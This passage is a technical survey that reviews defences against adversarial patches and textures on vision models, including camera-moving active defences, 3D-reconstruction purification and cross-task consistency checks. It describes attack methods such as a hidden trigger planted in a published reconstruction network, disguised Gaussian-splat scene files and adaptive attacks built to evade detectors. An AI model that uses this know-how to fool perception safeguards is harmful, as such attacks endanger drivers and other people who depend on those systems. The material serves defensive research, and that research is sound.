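Defenders can reply that certificates are useful even if they never cover a whole outfit or car, because they rule out the cheapest attacks. Anyone can print a sticker and put it on a sign in minutes. Wrapping the Peugeot took a full set of printed film panels, and people notice a car like that. An attacker who has to use something large spends more and is more likely to be caught.

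This argument is good for images that have a certificate, but many don't. Attackers can also keep the total patch area small while breaking the defence's other assumptions, such as the number of patches. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the image but 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each. Masking defences also usually need the patch's size and shape in advance, which *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) calls impractical.

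A patch also grows in the image as the camera approaches. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the unsolved problems. A sticker 32 pixels wide at 10 metres is 64 pixels wide at 5 metres and 150 at about 2 metres. A car could remember how it read a road sign from farther away and rely on that reading, but a robot has to come close to an object to pick it up.

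Size is a weaker deterrent for clothing because a full printed outfit costs only a little more than a printed shirt, and ordinary camouflage clothing is already patterned all over.

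## Moving the camera to gather more evidence

A masking defence can use only what one image shows outside the mask. If a sticker covers the front of a mug, a robot with a movable camera can also look at the mug from the side. Researchers call this an active defence. Masking, purification and adversarial training are passive because they work with whatever image the camera provides. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025), a survey of robots that navigate on their own, draws the same distinction.

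Choosing views is an old topic in robotics. *Viewpoint Matters* (Yi et al., 2026) credits Ruzena Bajcsy with pioneering active perception, in which a machine moves its sensors to understand a scene better. Roboticists have since studied where to put a camera next to reconstruct or recognise an object. In *Embodied Active Defense*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) used active perception to defend against adversarial patches, and to their knowledge were the first to do so.

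### How EAD works

Embodied Active Defence (EAD) uses two networks. At step $t$ the camera provides an image $o_t$. The perception network combines it with $b_{t-1}$, a set of numbers that summarises the earlier views and is called the belief. It returns an updated belief and a prediction $\hat{y}_t$. The policy network then uses the belief to choose a camera movement $a_t$:

$$\{\hat{y}_t, b_t\} = f(o_t, b_{t-1}; \theta), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(b_t; \phi)$$

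The camera rotates to the side and up or down, then takes another picture from the new position, and the cycle repeats.

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ and $\phi$ of both networks together:

$$\min_{\theta, \phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}_x} L(\hat{y}_t, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a scene, $y$ its correct label and $\mathcal{P}_x$ the set of patches that fool the original model in that scene. EAD needs a differentiable renderer to train the policy, because the gradient has to pass from the prediction through the image to the camera movement that produced it.

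### What a new view is worth

Wu and colleagues explain the choice of views with mutual information, which measures how much the next image is expected to reveal about the correct label:

$$I(o_t; y \mid b_{t-1}) = H(y \mid b_{t-1}) - H(y \mid b_{t-1}, o_t)$$

$H$ is the entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the label. If an object is equally likely to be a mug or a bowl, the entropy is 1 bit. A view that makes "mug" 90% likely reduces it to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. Mutual information is the average gain over everything the new view might show.

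Nobody can calculate this directly for real images, but Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound. For a training batch with $K$ labels, it is

$$I(o_t; y \mid b_{t-1}) \ge \log K + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q_\theta(y \mid b_{t-1}, o_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_\theta(y^{(k)} \mid b_{t-1}, o_t)}\right]$$

where $q_\theta$ is the network's estimate of each label's probability. The fraction grows as the network gets better at picking the correct label out of the batch, so training raises the bound. With unlimited data and network capacity, the policy would always choose the next view that reduces uncertainty most.

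This is a reason to expect the camera movements to be useful, but it doesn't guarantee robustness. The average covers only the scenes and patches used in training, and an attacker chooses a pattern after training. A new view of that pattern might reduce uncertainty by making the network more confident in the wrong label.

### Planning several steps ahead

EAD greedily looks for the most informative next view without considering where that leaves the camera. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, found that EAD often returned to positions it had already tried, including ones where the patch worked well. A better plan might accept an uninformative view now to reach the far side of the object later.

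Their successor to EAD, called Rein-EAD, therefore trains for the prediction after $H$ steps:

$$\min_{\theta, \phi} \; \mathbb{E} \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}_x} \Big[ L(\hat{y}_H, y) + \lambda\, H(\hat{y}_H \mid b_{H-1}, o_H) \Big]$$

The second term penalises an uncertain final prediction. Yang and colleagues prove that the best plan over $H$ steps gains at least as much information as the greedy one. This follows almost directly from the definition, since the greedy plan is one of the plans they compare. The proof doesn't show how large the advantage is.

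Sending gradients back through many camera movements takes a lot of memory, and real surroundings provide no gradients at all. Rein-EAD instead trains the policy by reinforcement learning, which tries movements and makes well-rewarded ones more likely. The reward at each step is

$$r_t = L(\hat{y}_{t-1}, y) - \gamma\, L(\hat{y}_t, y)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Leaving out the discount, if the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5 and then to 0.4, the rewards are 0.5 and 1.1. They add up to 1.6, the total improvement, so a policy loses nothing by passing through a poor view on the way to a good one.

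Using the correct label in the reward matters because a fall in entropy can also mean growing confidence in a wrong answer. When the team rewarded only a fall in entropy, the strongest face attack succeeded in 11.4% of trials, compared with 7.4% for the full method.

### Patches collected in advance

Neither method optimises new patches throughout training, which would be slow. EAD used patches of random noise. Wu and colleagues argue that enough random patches would include every adversarial one, but no training run could use that many. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels has 300 colour values, and even if each could only be fully on or off, there would be about $10^{90}$ patterns. The random patches more plausibly teach the network to rely on the rest of the scene.

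Rein-EAD trains on patches optimised beforehand against its image-recognition network. Preparing about 50,000 training examples took around 20 minutes on eight graphics processors. In the face tests, training on these patches lowered the strongest attack's success rate from 12.8% to 7.4%. Yang and colleagues call this approach adversary-agnostic, which is a little generous because the training patches and many of the test patches come from gradient attacks on the same network.

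### Patterned glasses on simulated faces

For face recognition, both teams used a generative model to turn photographs of celebrities into 3D heads, so the sides of each head are partly estimated. The attacker put patterned glasses on a head, covering 8% of the image. The glasses either stop the recogniser from matching two pictures of the same person (a dodging attack) or make it match two different people (an impersonation attack).

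The teams tested 100 pairs of faces for each kind of attack. MIM optimises the pattern for a single view, 3DAdv over 3D viewpoints up to 15° from the front, and the adaptive attack over random camera movements with the defence in place. PatchZero, a passive defence that finds and blanks out patches, was trained on patches made with expectation over transformation (EOT). EAD took four steps and Rein-EAD up to 16.

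| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Dodging: MIM | Dodging: 3DAdv | Dodging: adaptive | Impersonation: 3DAdv | Impersonation: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% | 89.0% | 100% |
| PatchZero | 85.9% | 6.1% | 20.4% | 69.4% | 27.4% | 61.0% |
| EAD | 90.5% | 0.0% | 13.7% | 22.1% | 7.2% | 8.3% |
| Rein-EAD | 89.0% | 1.0% | 13.5% | 8.2% | 7.4% | 4.2% |

The active defences did much better than PatchZero against adaptive attacks and didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary faces. Planning ahead made no difference against the attacks that ignored the defence, where EAD and Rein-EAD both had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 4.4% over MIM, 3DAdv and two others.

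Rein-EAD's advantage in the adaptive columns is less certain than it looks. An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't, but the adaptive attack on Rein-EAD succeeded less often than 3DAdv. It probably missed patterns that would have worked. The researchers also attacked EAD end to end, following the gradient through all four steps. They ran out of memory when they tried this on 16 steps, so the results don't include the most direct attack on Rein-EAD.

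### What the 95% is measured against

Both papers report that their method reduces attack success by 95%. This figure fits only a comparison with no defence, although both papers give it when comparing their method with the best earlier defences. Across the four non-adaptive face attacks, with dodging and impersonation combined, EAD lowered the average attack success rate from 98.1% to 4.4%, a reduction of 95.5%. The trained PatchZero lowered it to 12.5%, and EAD's rate is about 65% below that.

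Even this comparison favours the active methods, because they use several images and PatchZero uses only one. A fairer test would also give PatchZero the extra views.

### Scanned objects and simulated cars

Yang and colleagues also trained Rein-EAD to classify scanned household objects, setting aside 1,192 of them for testing. The camera could move up to 90° to either side and as high as directly overhead. The attacker painted a patch on the object's surface, covering 20% of the object's bounding box as seen from the front, and used MeshAdv to optimise the patch over views from the camera's whole range.

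| Defence | Accuracy without attack | ASR: MIM | ASR: MeshAdv | ASR: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 100% | 96.2% | 100% |
| DIFFender | 80.2% | 20.6% | 61.4% | 45.1% |
| SAC | 88.0% | 10.3% | 10.5% | 57.0% |
| PatchZero | 88.0% | 5.3% | 7.5% | 80.7% |
| Rein-EAD | 88.9% | 3.2% | 4.3% | 29.0% |

SAC and PatchZero were again trained on EOT patches. Rein-EAD did best in every column, but the adaptive attack still fooled it in more than a quarter of trials.

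In the CARLA driving simulator, the team put patches on the sides of 41 kinds of vehicle and let the camera move up to 60° either way. A camouflage patch made with AdvCaT's method lowered the undefended detector's average precision (AP) from 81.0% to 38.9%. PatchZero raised it only to 40.5% because it didn't detect the camouflage patch, while Rein-EAD raised it to 82.9%. The same 41 kinds of vehicle appeared in training, so this experiment didn't test Rein-EAD on unfamiliar ones.

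EAD's results in its earlier driving test were less impressive. The patches, which Wu and colleagues put on roadside billboards, made a detector miss nearby vehicles. The attacks lowered AP from 46.6% to between 30.6% and 34.2%, and EAD raised it to just over 39%, recovering roughly half the loss.

### Patterns that work from every side

A new view can help in two ways. The pattern may lose strength when the camera leaves the positions it was designed for, or the camera may see more of the untouched object. An experiment on impersonation separates the two fairly well. Wu and colleagues first gave an ordinary face recogniser extra views from random positions, then added EAD's parts one at a time:

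| Method | ASR: MIM | ASR: 3DAdv |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recogniser, random views | 4.2% | 76.8% |
| EAD's perception network, random views | 18.1% | 30.8% |
| With learned camera movements | 3.1% | 11.3% |
| With random-noise patches in training | 4.1% | 7.2% |

Random views defeated the pattern made for one view but did little against the pattern made for many views. Most of the improvement against 3DAdv came from learning how to combine the views, and the learned movements reduced the attack success rate further. The pattern still worked from the new positions, so EAD must have been using the rest of the face.

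That requires enough of the face to be visible. When the glasses grew from 8% to 12% of the image, the success rate of 3DAdv dodging attacks against Rein-EAD rose from 13.5% to 34.0%. In the object tests, Rein-EAD kept classifying a doll as broccoli because a patch covered the doll's face, even after viewing the doll from other positions.

MeshAdv is closest to the hardest case, because its pattern accounts for every position the camera can reach. But the pattern covers only part of the front of the object. From 90° to the side, the camera sees a patch on the front nearly edge-on, and most of what remains in view is untouched. Yang and colleagues limited the camera's angles so that it couldn't hide the patch. The limits in the face tests were tight, about 20° sideways and 14° vertically, but a range of 90° lets the camera hide much of the patch. The 4.3% ASR is therefore weak evidence about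 an object with an adversarial texture all over.

With such a texture, more views could even make things worse. Suppose each view of a painted bowl favours "hat" over "bowl" by three to one. A system that treats four views as independent evidence will favour "hat" by 81 to one. If only the first view is misleading and the other three favour "bowl" by three to one, the system will favour "bowl" by nine to one. It ends up more certain in both cases, so its certainty alone doesn't distinguish them. Neither paper tests a texture over the whole object, and even the AdvCaT camouflage covered only a patch.

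### An attack can also steer the camera

An adversarial object may influence where the camera goes next. Wu and colleagues tried to make patches that keep EAD's camera still. These patches succeeded in 16.8% of dodging trials against EAD, and similar patches succeeded in 2.1% against Rein-EAD. An attacker might gain more by sending the camera to positions where the pattern works best.

The mustard bottle that drew a robot towards it also moved the robot's camera, which was mounted on its wrist. When Lee and colleagues tested the attack on a robot with two cameras side by side, the robot still went to the bottle in 63.3% of attempts, down from 79.1%. The robot's controller had not learned to look for better views or combine them, so this isn't a test of EAD. But it shows that moving the camera gives little protection when the attacked model decides where the camera goes.

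### Robots, drones, cars and fixed cameras

EAD and Rein-EAD were tested only in simulation, where the camera moves instantly and the object stays still. Computation takes about 11.5 milliseconds per face on a graphics processor, so a real machine would spend most of its time moving.

Robot arms are the best candidates for moving the camera because they don't have to move it far. A wrist camera 40 centimetres from a bowl has to travel only about 21 centimetres to see it from an angle 30° further round. Some robot models already choose their views for other reasons. *ActiveVLA* (2026), for example, presents a vision-language-action model that selects viewpoints and zooms in to handle objects more precisely. Such a model could plausibly use the same ability to move away from the adversarial viewpoints that ViewFool finds.

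A drone 12 metres from a person has to fly about 6 metres for the same change of angle, which takes little more than a second at 5 metres a second. But the person can keep turning the patterned umbrella towards the drone, so the new view may look much like the old one.

A car 20 metres behind another would have to move about 10 metres sideways, or roughly three lanes, to change its viewing angle by about 27°. A car gets new views of a road sign as it drives past, but it can't choose them, and the angle changes most when the car is close to the sign. For a sign 3 metres to the side of the car's path, the viewing angle changes by only 13° as the car goes from 50 to 10 metres away, which takes 3 seconds at 30 mph.

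A fixed camera can't change its viewpoint, but it captures people and cars from different angles as they turn while passing. EAD's perception network could in principle combine those views without the policy network. The alternative is to install more cameras, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an active defence may need extra hardware.

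## Rebuilding the scene in 3D and checking consistency

A defender can compare views of the same object from several fixed cameras, or from one camera filming a car as it turns. If an attacker has added noise to each image file separately, the views will be inconsistent with each other. The defender can then fit a single 3D scene to all of them, hoping to remove the noise and keep the real object.

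Suppose 16 photographs show the same spot on the mug, and the attacker raises or lowers its red value by 8 at random in each. If the fitted colour is the average over the photographs, its typical error is 2, because averaging $n$ independent errors divides their typical size by $\sqrt{n}$.

In practice, less of the noise disappears. Zeybey, Ergezer and Nguyen (2024), in *Gaussian Splatting Under Attack*, took 41 photographs of each of eight everyday objects. They added noise to the object in every photograph to fool CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, and then fitted a Gaussian-splatting scene to 35 of the 41. CLIP's accuracy was as follows:

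| Images | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94.9% | 2.1% |
| Renderings from the 35 fitted viewpoints | 95.4% | 12.5% |
| Renderings from 6 new viewpoints | 91.2% | 35.4% |

The fit weakened the attack, especially at new viewpoints, but most of the effect survived. This is probably partly because the blobs' colours can vary with the viewing direction, so the scene can store some of the noise from each photograph separately. The noise is probably also correlated between neighbouring photographs, since an attack on the same model may push the same part of an object in a similar direction. The results varied between objects, though each had only six renderings from new viewpoints. CLIP recognised the hydrant in five of these, but the computer mouse and the suitcase in none.

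Before fitting a 3D scene, most systems work out where each camera was by matching points between photographs. *PoInit-of-View* (2026) reports that subtle inconsistencies between views can corrupt these matches, which leads to wrong camera positions and a severely degraded reconstruction.

### 3DPure: a new picture from one photograph

Often a defender has only one photograph. In *Allegory of the Cave* (2025), Päivänsalo, Chang and colleagues introduced 3DPure, which they describe as the first defence to clean an image by reconstructing 3D from a single view. It works in four steps:

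1. A program removes the background.
2. TripoSR, a reconstruction network, estimates the object's shape and colours, including the sides that the photograph doesn't show.
3. The program renders the object again, normally from the original viewpoint.
4. CLIP classifies the new picture.

The researchers tested about 1,000 images from each of three collections. They used the bird photographs twice, once with 200 species as the possible labels and once with six broad categories such as "bird", "dog" and "car". The attacker put a patch on the object, covering about 8% of the image. The table compares 3DPure with the stronger of two settings of DiffPure, the diffusion purifier:

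| Images | No attack: undefended | No attack: 3DPure | Patch: undefended | Patch: DiffPure | Patch: 3DPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO3D (everyday objects) | 80.6% | 62.9% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 43.9% |
| Caltech101 (101 categories) | 90.3% | 75.7% | 8.9% | 18.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds, 200 species | 64.2% | 41.0% | 3.3% | 5.2% | 18.3% |
| Birds, six categories | 100% | 99.5% | 5.9% | 19.5% | 97.0% |

3DPure helps far more than DiffPure against patches, but it lowers accuracy on unattacked pictures by 15 to 23 percentage points in three of the four tests. The bird results suggest that accuracy drops because the reconstruction keeps enough detail to identify a bird but often loses the markings that distinguish species.

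Against faint noise on the object, 3DPure raised accuracy on CO3D from 12.2% to 47.6%, while DiffPure raised it to 54.2%. 3DPure did worse when the attacker could put a patch anywhere in the image than when the patch had to be on the object, with an accuracy of only 18.7% on CO3D. The researchers had expected a patch on the object to be the worst case, since removing the background might remove any other patch. Perhaps the patch disrupted the background removal. Against these patches on Caltech101, accuracy was 34.6% with heavy JPEG compression and 25.6% with 3DPure.

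With a single photograph, there are no other views to check the noise against, so 3DPure's protection must come from what TripoSR has learned about ordinary objects and from the detail it fails to reproduce. Päivänsalo and colleagues report that the patch either disappeared or was badly distorted. Rendering the object from other angles brought no net benefit. Unlike a photograph taken from a new position, a new rendering adds no evidence about the sides that the original photograph didn't show.

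None of the attacks in the paper was optimised through the reconstruction. The strongest noise attack used random shifts and distortions of the image, which are a weak substitute for TripoSR's gradient. The tests also used only digital patches and noise. A texture that covers a whole bowl would be harder to remove, because TripoSR is supposed to reproduce the bowl's colours.

### DefenseSplat: filter first, then fit

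*DefenseSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from many photographs and defends the reconstruction instead of a classifier. It defends against Poison-Splat, an attack that adds faint changes to the photographs to make Gaussian splatting create far too many blobs, which slows down the server and can exhaust its memory. *RemedyGS* (2025) addresses the same kind of attack with a network trained to clean the photographs.

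To find out where Poison-Splat's changes lie, Qiao and colleagues separated fine detail from broad shapes with a wavelet transform, as ASD does for clothing. They then counted the points they could match between neighbouring photographs. The attack reduced matches much more in the fine detail, so the changes there are inconsistent between views.

DefenseSplat therefore sets all the fine-detail values to zero and rebuilds each photograph from the broad shapes alone. With the simplest wavelet, this replaces each block of four pixels with their average. It then fits a new scene to the filtered photographs. Where the photographs are still inconsistent, the fit tends to average their colours, which blurs the remaining noise.

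Some of the added patterns do agree between views, and the fit reproduces them with long, thin blobs. DefenseSplat discourages these with an extra loss:

$$L_{scale} = \max(0,\; \nu - \tau)$$

Here $\nu$ measures how unequal a blob's three dimensions are, and $\tau$ is the inequality allowed without a penalty. The next table shows results on a standard set of scenes, with changes of at most 16 colour levels. PSNR measures how closely the renderings match the clean photographs, and an increase of 3 means the squared error has halved.

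| Photographs | Defence | Blobs | Fitting time | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 2.62 million | 38 min | 29.06 |
| Clean | DefenseSplat | 1.79 million | 32 min | 28.79 |
| Attacked | None | 5.91 million | 61 min | 25.18 |
| Attacked | DefenseSplat | 2.16 million | 34 min | 27.47 |

The defence prevented the extra computation with little harm to clean scenes, but it was less successful at restoring the picture after a stronger attack. On a second set of scenes, with changes of up to 64 levels, it reduced the number of blobs from 4.07 million to 1.71 million, close to the clean figure of 1.56 million. But PSNR rose only from 15.55 to 19.38, far below the 28.06 for clean photographs.

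Qiao and colleagues also tested the defence on two objects against what they call an adaptive attack, and it again kept the number of blobs down. That attack keeps the altered photographs similar to the clean ones. It isn't adaptive in the sense of targeting this defence, because it doesn't try to move the changes into broad shapes, which the filter preserves and physical attackers already use.

### Why a consistent scene passes

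*GHOSTSPLAT* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) includes a proposition that sets a limit on every defence that only restores consistency. The paper studies a hidden trigger in networks that reconstruct a Gaussian-splatting scene from two photographs in one pass. The attacker retrains a public network and publishes the altered version. It works normally until someone adds a faint striped pattern to the input photographs, and then it inserts or deletes an object in the scene. With the trigger, the inserted object appeared in 96% of 200 scenes that the attacker hadn't used for training, and it never appeared without the trigger.

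The proposition needs two definitions. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the scenes that a given 3D format can store. For a fixed list of viewpoints, let $R(G)$ be the set of images that scene $G$ produces. The consistent sets of images are then

$$\mathcal{M} = \{R(G) : G \in \mathcal{F}\}$$

A defence that only restores consistency takes a set of images $Y$ and returns the closest consistent set:

$$D(Y) = \arg\min_{Z \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert Z - Y \rVert$$

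The proof takes four steps:

1. The network outputs a single scene from $\mathcal{F}$, so its renderings $Y$ belong to $\mathcal{M}$ by definition.
2. The defence may therefore choose $Z = Y$, which is at distance 0.
3. No distance is below 0, and every other set of images is at a distance above 0.
4. The defence must return $Y$ unchanged.

Improving how the 3D reconstruction is fitted cannot remove an attack that already fits. This argument is close to a tautology, and it does not depend on whether the scene is malicious.

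Even an inconsistent attack can survive the defence. Gao and colleagues prove that the defence removes the attack if the clean images are the consistent set closest to the attacked ones, which depends on how the defender measures distance. Suppose a spot on the mug has a red value of 100 and the attacker changes it to 200 in one of five photographs. If the colour can't vary with the viewing direction, minimising the usual squared distance gives the average, 120, so a fifth of the change survives. Minimising the absolute distance gives the median, 100, which removes the change. If the spot is 200 in all five photographs, both methods return 200.

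In the team's tests, taking the median over five views always removed an object that appeared in only one view, but the share of scenes with an object inserted consistently across views stayed at 98%. Intensive retraining on clean data did work on the one network tested. Retraining brings in information from outside the scene, as a trusted earlier picture of the same place would.

Gao and colleagues tested only digital triggers and left physical capture open, but it seems reasonable to extend the same argument to photographs of a painted object. Photographs of a painted bowl all show one real bowl, so a 3D-consistent set of images lies very close to them. The small difference consists of sensor noise and of highlights and fine detail that the 3D format can't reproduce. The defence can't change the photographs by more than that, so the paint would remain.

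*AdvScene* offers some support, since its renderings of patched objects fooled models about as often as real photographs did. However, *AdvScene* inserted the patches into clean reconstructions instead of rebuilding the scenes from photographs of patched objects. AdvSerial's clothing also kept part of its effect against Sparse4D-v3, which combines images from several cameras, but that test was also digital.

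Paint doesn't change an object's shape, so a defence could classify the reconstructed shape alone. 3DPure builds a 3D model of the object but then renders it in colour and classifies the image, so an adversarial texture can still influence the answer.

### Colours that change with the viewing angle

The 3D format determines which scenes count as consistent. If each blob can have different colours from different directions, the set $\mathcal{M}$ also contains scenes that no ordinary paint could produce. This freedom was a flaw in PGA, the car attack, because nobody could print the result. *ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses it deliberately to attack scene files, which people download to generate training images or test robots.

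A typical Gaussian-splatting file stores nine numbers per colour channel for each blob, and these describe how the colour changes with direction. The attacker downloads a scene and renders it from many viewpoints. An image generator then edits about 25 of the pictures from a chosen region, for example to make a car look like grass from above. Finally, the attacker adjusts the scene to minimise

$$\alpha \sum_{c \in \text{chosen}} L\big(I(c),\, \tilde{x}_c\big) + \beta \sum_{c \in \text{other}} L\big(I(c),\, I_0(c)\big)$$

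Here $I(c)$ is the new rendering from viewpoint $c$, $\tilde{x}_c$ is the edited picture, and $I_0(c)$ is the original rendering. The first sum makes the false appearance visible from the chosen region, and the second keeps the object looking normal from everywhere else. The attack takes about 36 minutes on one GPU and doesn't require access to the detector.

Hull and colleagues tested six detectors. In views where the detectors had found the original object, they missed the car disguised as grass 65.4% of the time and a stop sign disguised as a clock 58.6% of the time. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a similar attack, in which YOLOv8 missed a car disguised as a road in 78 of 80 views from above but found it in 80 of 110 views from other angles, where it looked normal.

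The team then tried DefenseSplat by rendering the attacked scenes, filtering the pictures and fitting new scenes to them. The table shows how often the detectors found the object:

| Object and disguise | Original scene | Attacked | After DefenseSplat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car as grass | 52.8% | 24.8% | 13.2% |
| Car as road | 52.8% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| Stop sign as clock | 82.5% | 26.3% | 32.7% |
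| Stop sign as sports ball | 82.5% | 28.8% | 46.7% |
| Chair as flooring | 82.4% | 10.5% | 12.8% |
| Horse as zebra | 64.4% | 34.6% | 32.6% |
| Overall | 70.1% | 25.6% | 28.3% |

DefenseSplat recovered only 6.1% of the lost detections overall, and the results varied widely between objects. It recovered a third of the lost detections for the stop sign disguised as a ball, but made the car disguised as grass even harder to detect.

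DefenseSplat was built to filter out faint, fine noise, whereas ComplicitSplat replaces an object's whole appearance. The new scene can also store colours that change with viewing direction, so it can reproduce the attack. Hull and colleagues had to recreate DefenseSplat from its description, and they checked their version on only a few scenes, where it reduced the number of blobs at least as much as the original.

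Hull and colleagues tried forbidding colours that change with direction on the car disguised as grass, and the attack from above remained about as strong. They conclude that a defender can't stop the attack this way. But the roof of a car is hardly visible from the ground, so a roof that is always green can fool a camera overhead without looking odd from the street. The restriction could make more difference for a stop sign, whose front has to look normal from one angle and like a clock from another. The team didn't report that test and didn't study printed objects.

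### Agreement between two tasks

Another check is whether two models' outputs for the same photograph are consistent. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared the edges in an image with the edges in a map of estimated distances and in a segmentation, which labels every pixel. At a setting that raised false alarms on 5% of clean images, the check detected up to 100% of attacked images, depending on the strength of the attack. With a camera that takes 20 pictures a second, that setting would raise about one false alarm every second.

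In August 2026, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compared an object detector with a network for instance segmentation, which marks the pixels of each separate object. A box and a marked object agree if they have the same label and overlap enough, for instance by half. With $N_{det}$ objects from the detector, $N_{seg}$ from the segmentation network and $m$ agreeing pairs, their score simplifies to

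$$C = \frac{2m}{N_{det} + N_{seg}}$$

If the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation network finds eight, and seven pairs agree, the score is 14/18, or 0.78. If an attack makes the detector draw 40 boxes and only three pairs agree, the score falls to 6/48, or 0.13. The system raises an alarm when the score is below a threshold.

The researchers tested 30 pairs of networks on 1,000 street photographs, using digital noise of up to 16 colour levels. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores lower than a randomly chosen clean one. It was above 85% for every pair and reached 99.9% for the best.

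Surprisingly, the pairs that detected attacks best consisted of similar networks. Attacks transfer easily between such networks, but the transferred attack caused different mistakes in each, with false objects of different kinds, numbers and sizes. Because both networks can fail, the car may still have no usable answer. In one case, an attack on a detector reduced its accuracy from 30.2% to 0.18%, and that of the similar segmentation network from 19.8% to 1.5%.

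An attacker who knows about the check can target both networks. The joint attack maximises the sum of their losses. A stronger, adaptive version also rewards agreement between their outputs, with a weight $\beta$ that sets how much agreement counts. Chen and colleagues tried both on one pair:

| Attack | Detector's accuracy | Segmentation accuracy | Average agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 19.8% | 0.91 |
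| Detector only | 0.04% | 7.1% | 0.10 |
| Segmentation only | 18.2% | 0.01% | 0.06 |
| Joint | 0.12% | 0.37% | 0.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.2% | 2.7% | 0.52 |

The joint attack ruined both outputs, but the networks still made different mistakes, so the score stayed well below normal. The adaptive attack raised the score further while doing nearly as much damage. Even with $\beta = 0.995$, the AUC was 0.95. This is a good result for a check that needs no retraining, though the researchers acknowledge that their adaptive attack's loss function could be improved.

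Both attacks disrupt the whole picture, while a physical attacker may want to hide just one object. Suppose both networks detect the same ten cars, but only the segmentation network detects a stop sign. The score is 20/21, or 0.95, which is above the clean average in the table. If neither network detects the sign, the score is a perfect 1. An alarm for every unmatched object would catch the first case, but it would also raise many false alarms, since the clean average of 0.91 shows that the networks often disagree without any attack.

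The check worked in a small road test. Chen and colleagues printed a stop sign with a pattern designed to fool the object detector, then drove towards it from 50 metres. The detector failed at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation network still found the sign, and the system raised an alarm in real time. The system only logged the alarm and didn't pass it to the driving software.

Unlike a 3D consistency check, this method can expose a real printed object, because it relies on the models having different weaknesses rather than on the geometry of the scene. The paper describes a test of only one sign and doesn't report the number of approaches or false alarms, so the test doesn't show how often the method would succeed. The pattern also targeted only the detector. Chen and colleagues didn't print their joint or adaptive attack, although *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* had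 already presented a single car pattern designed to fool both a detector and a depth network in simulation.
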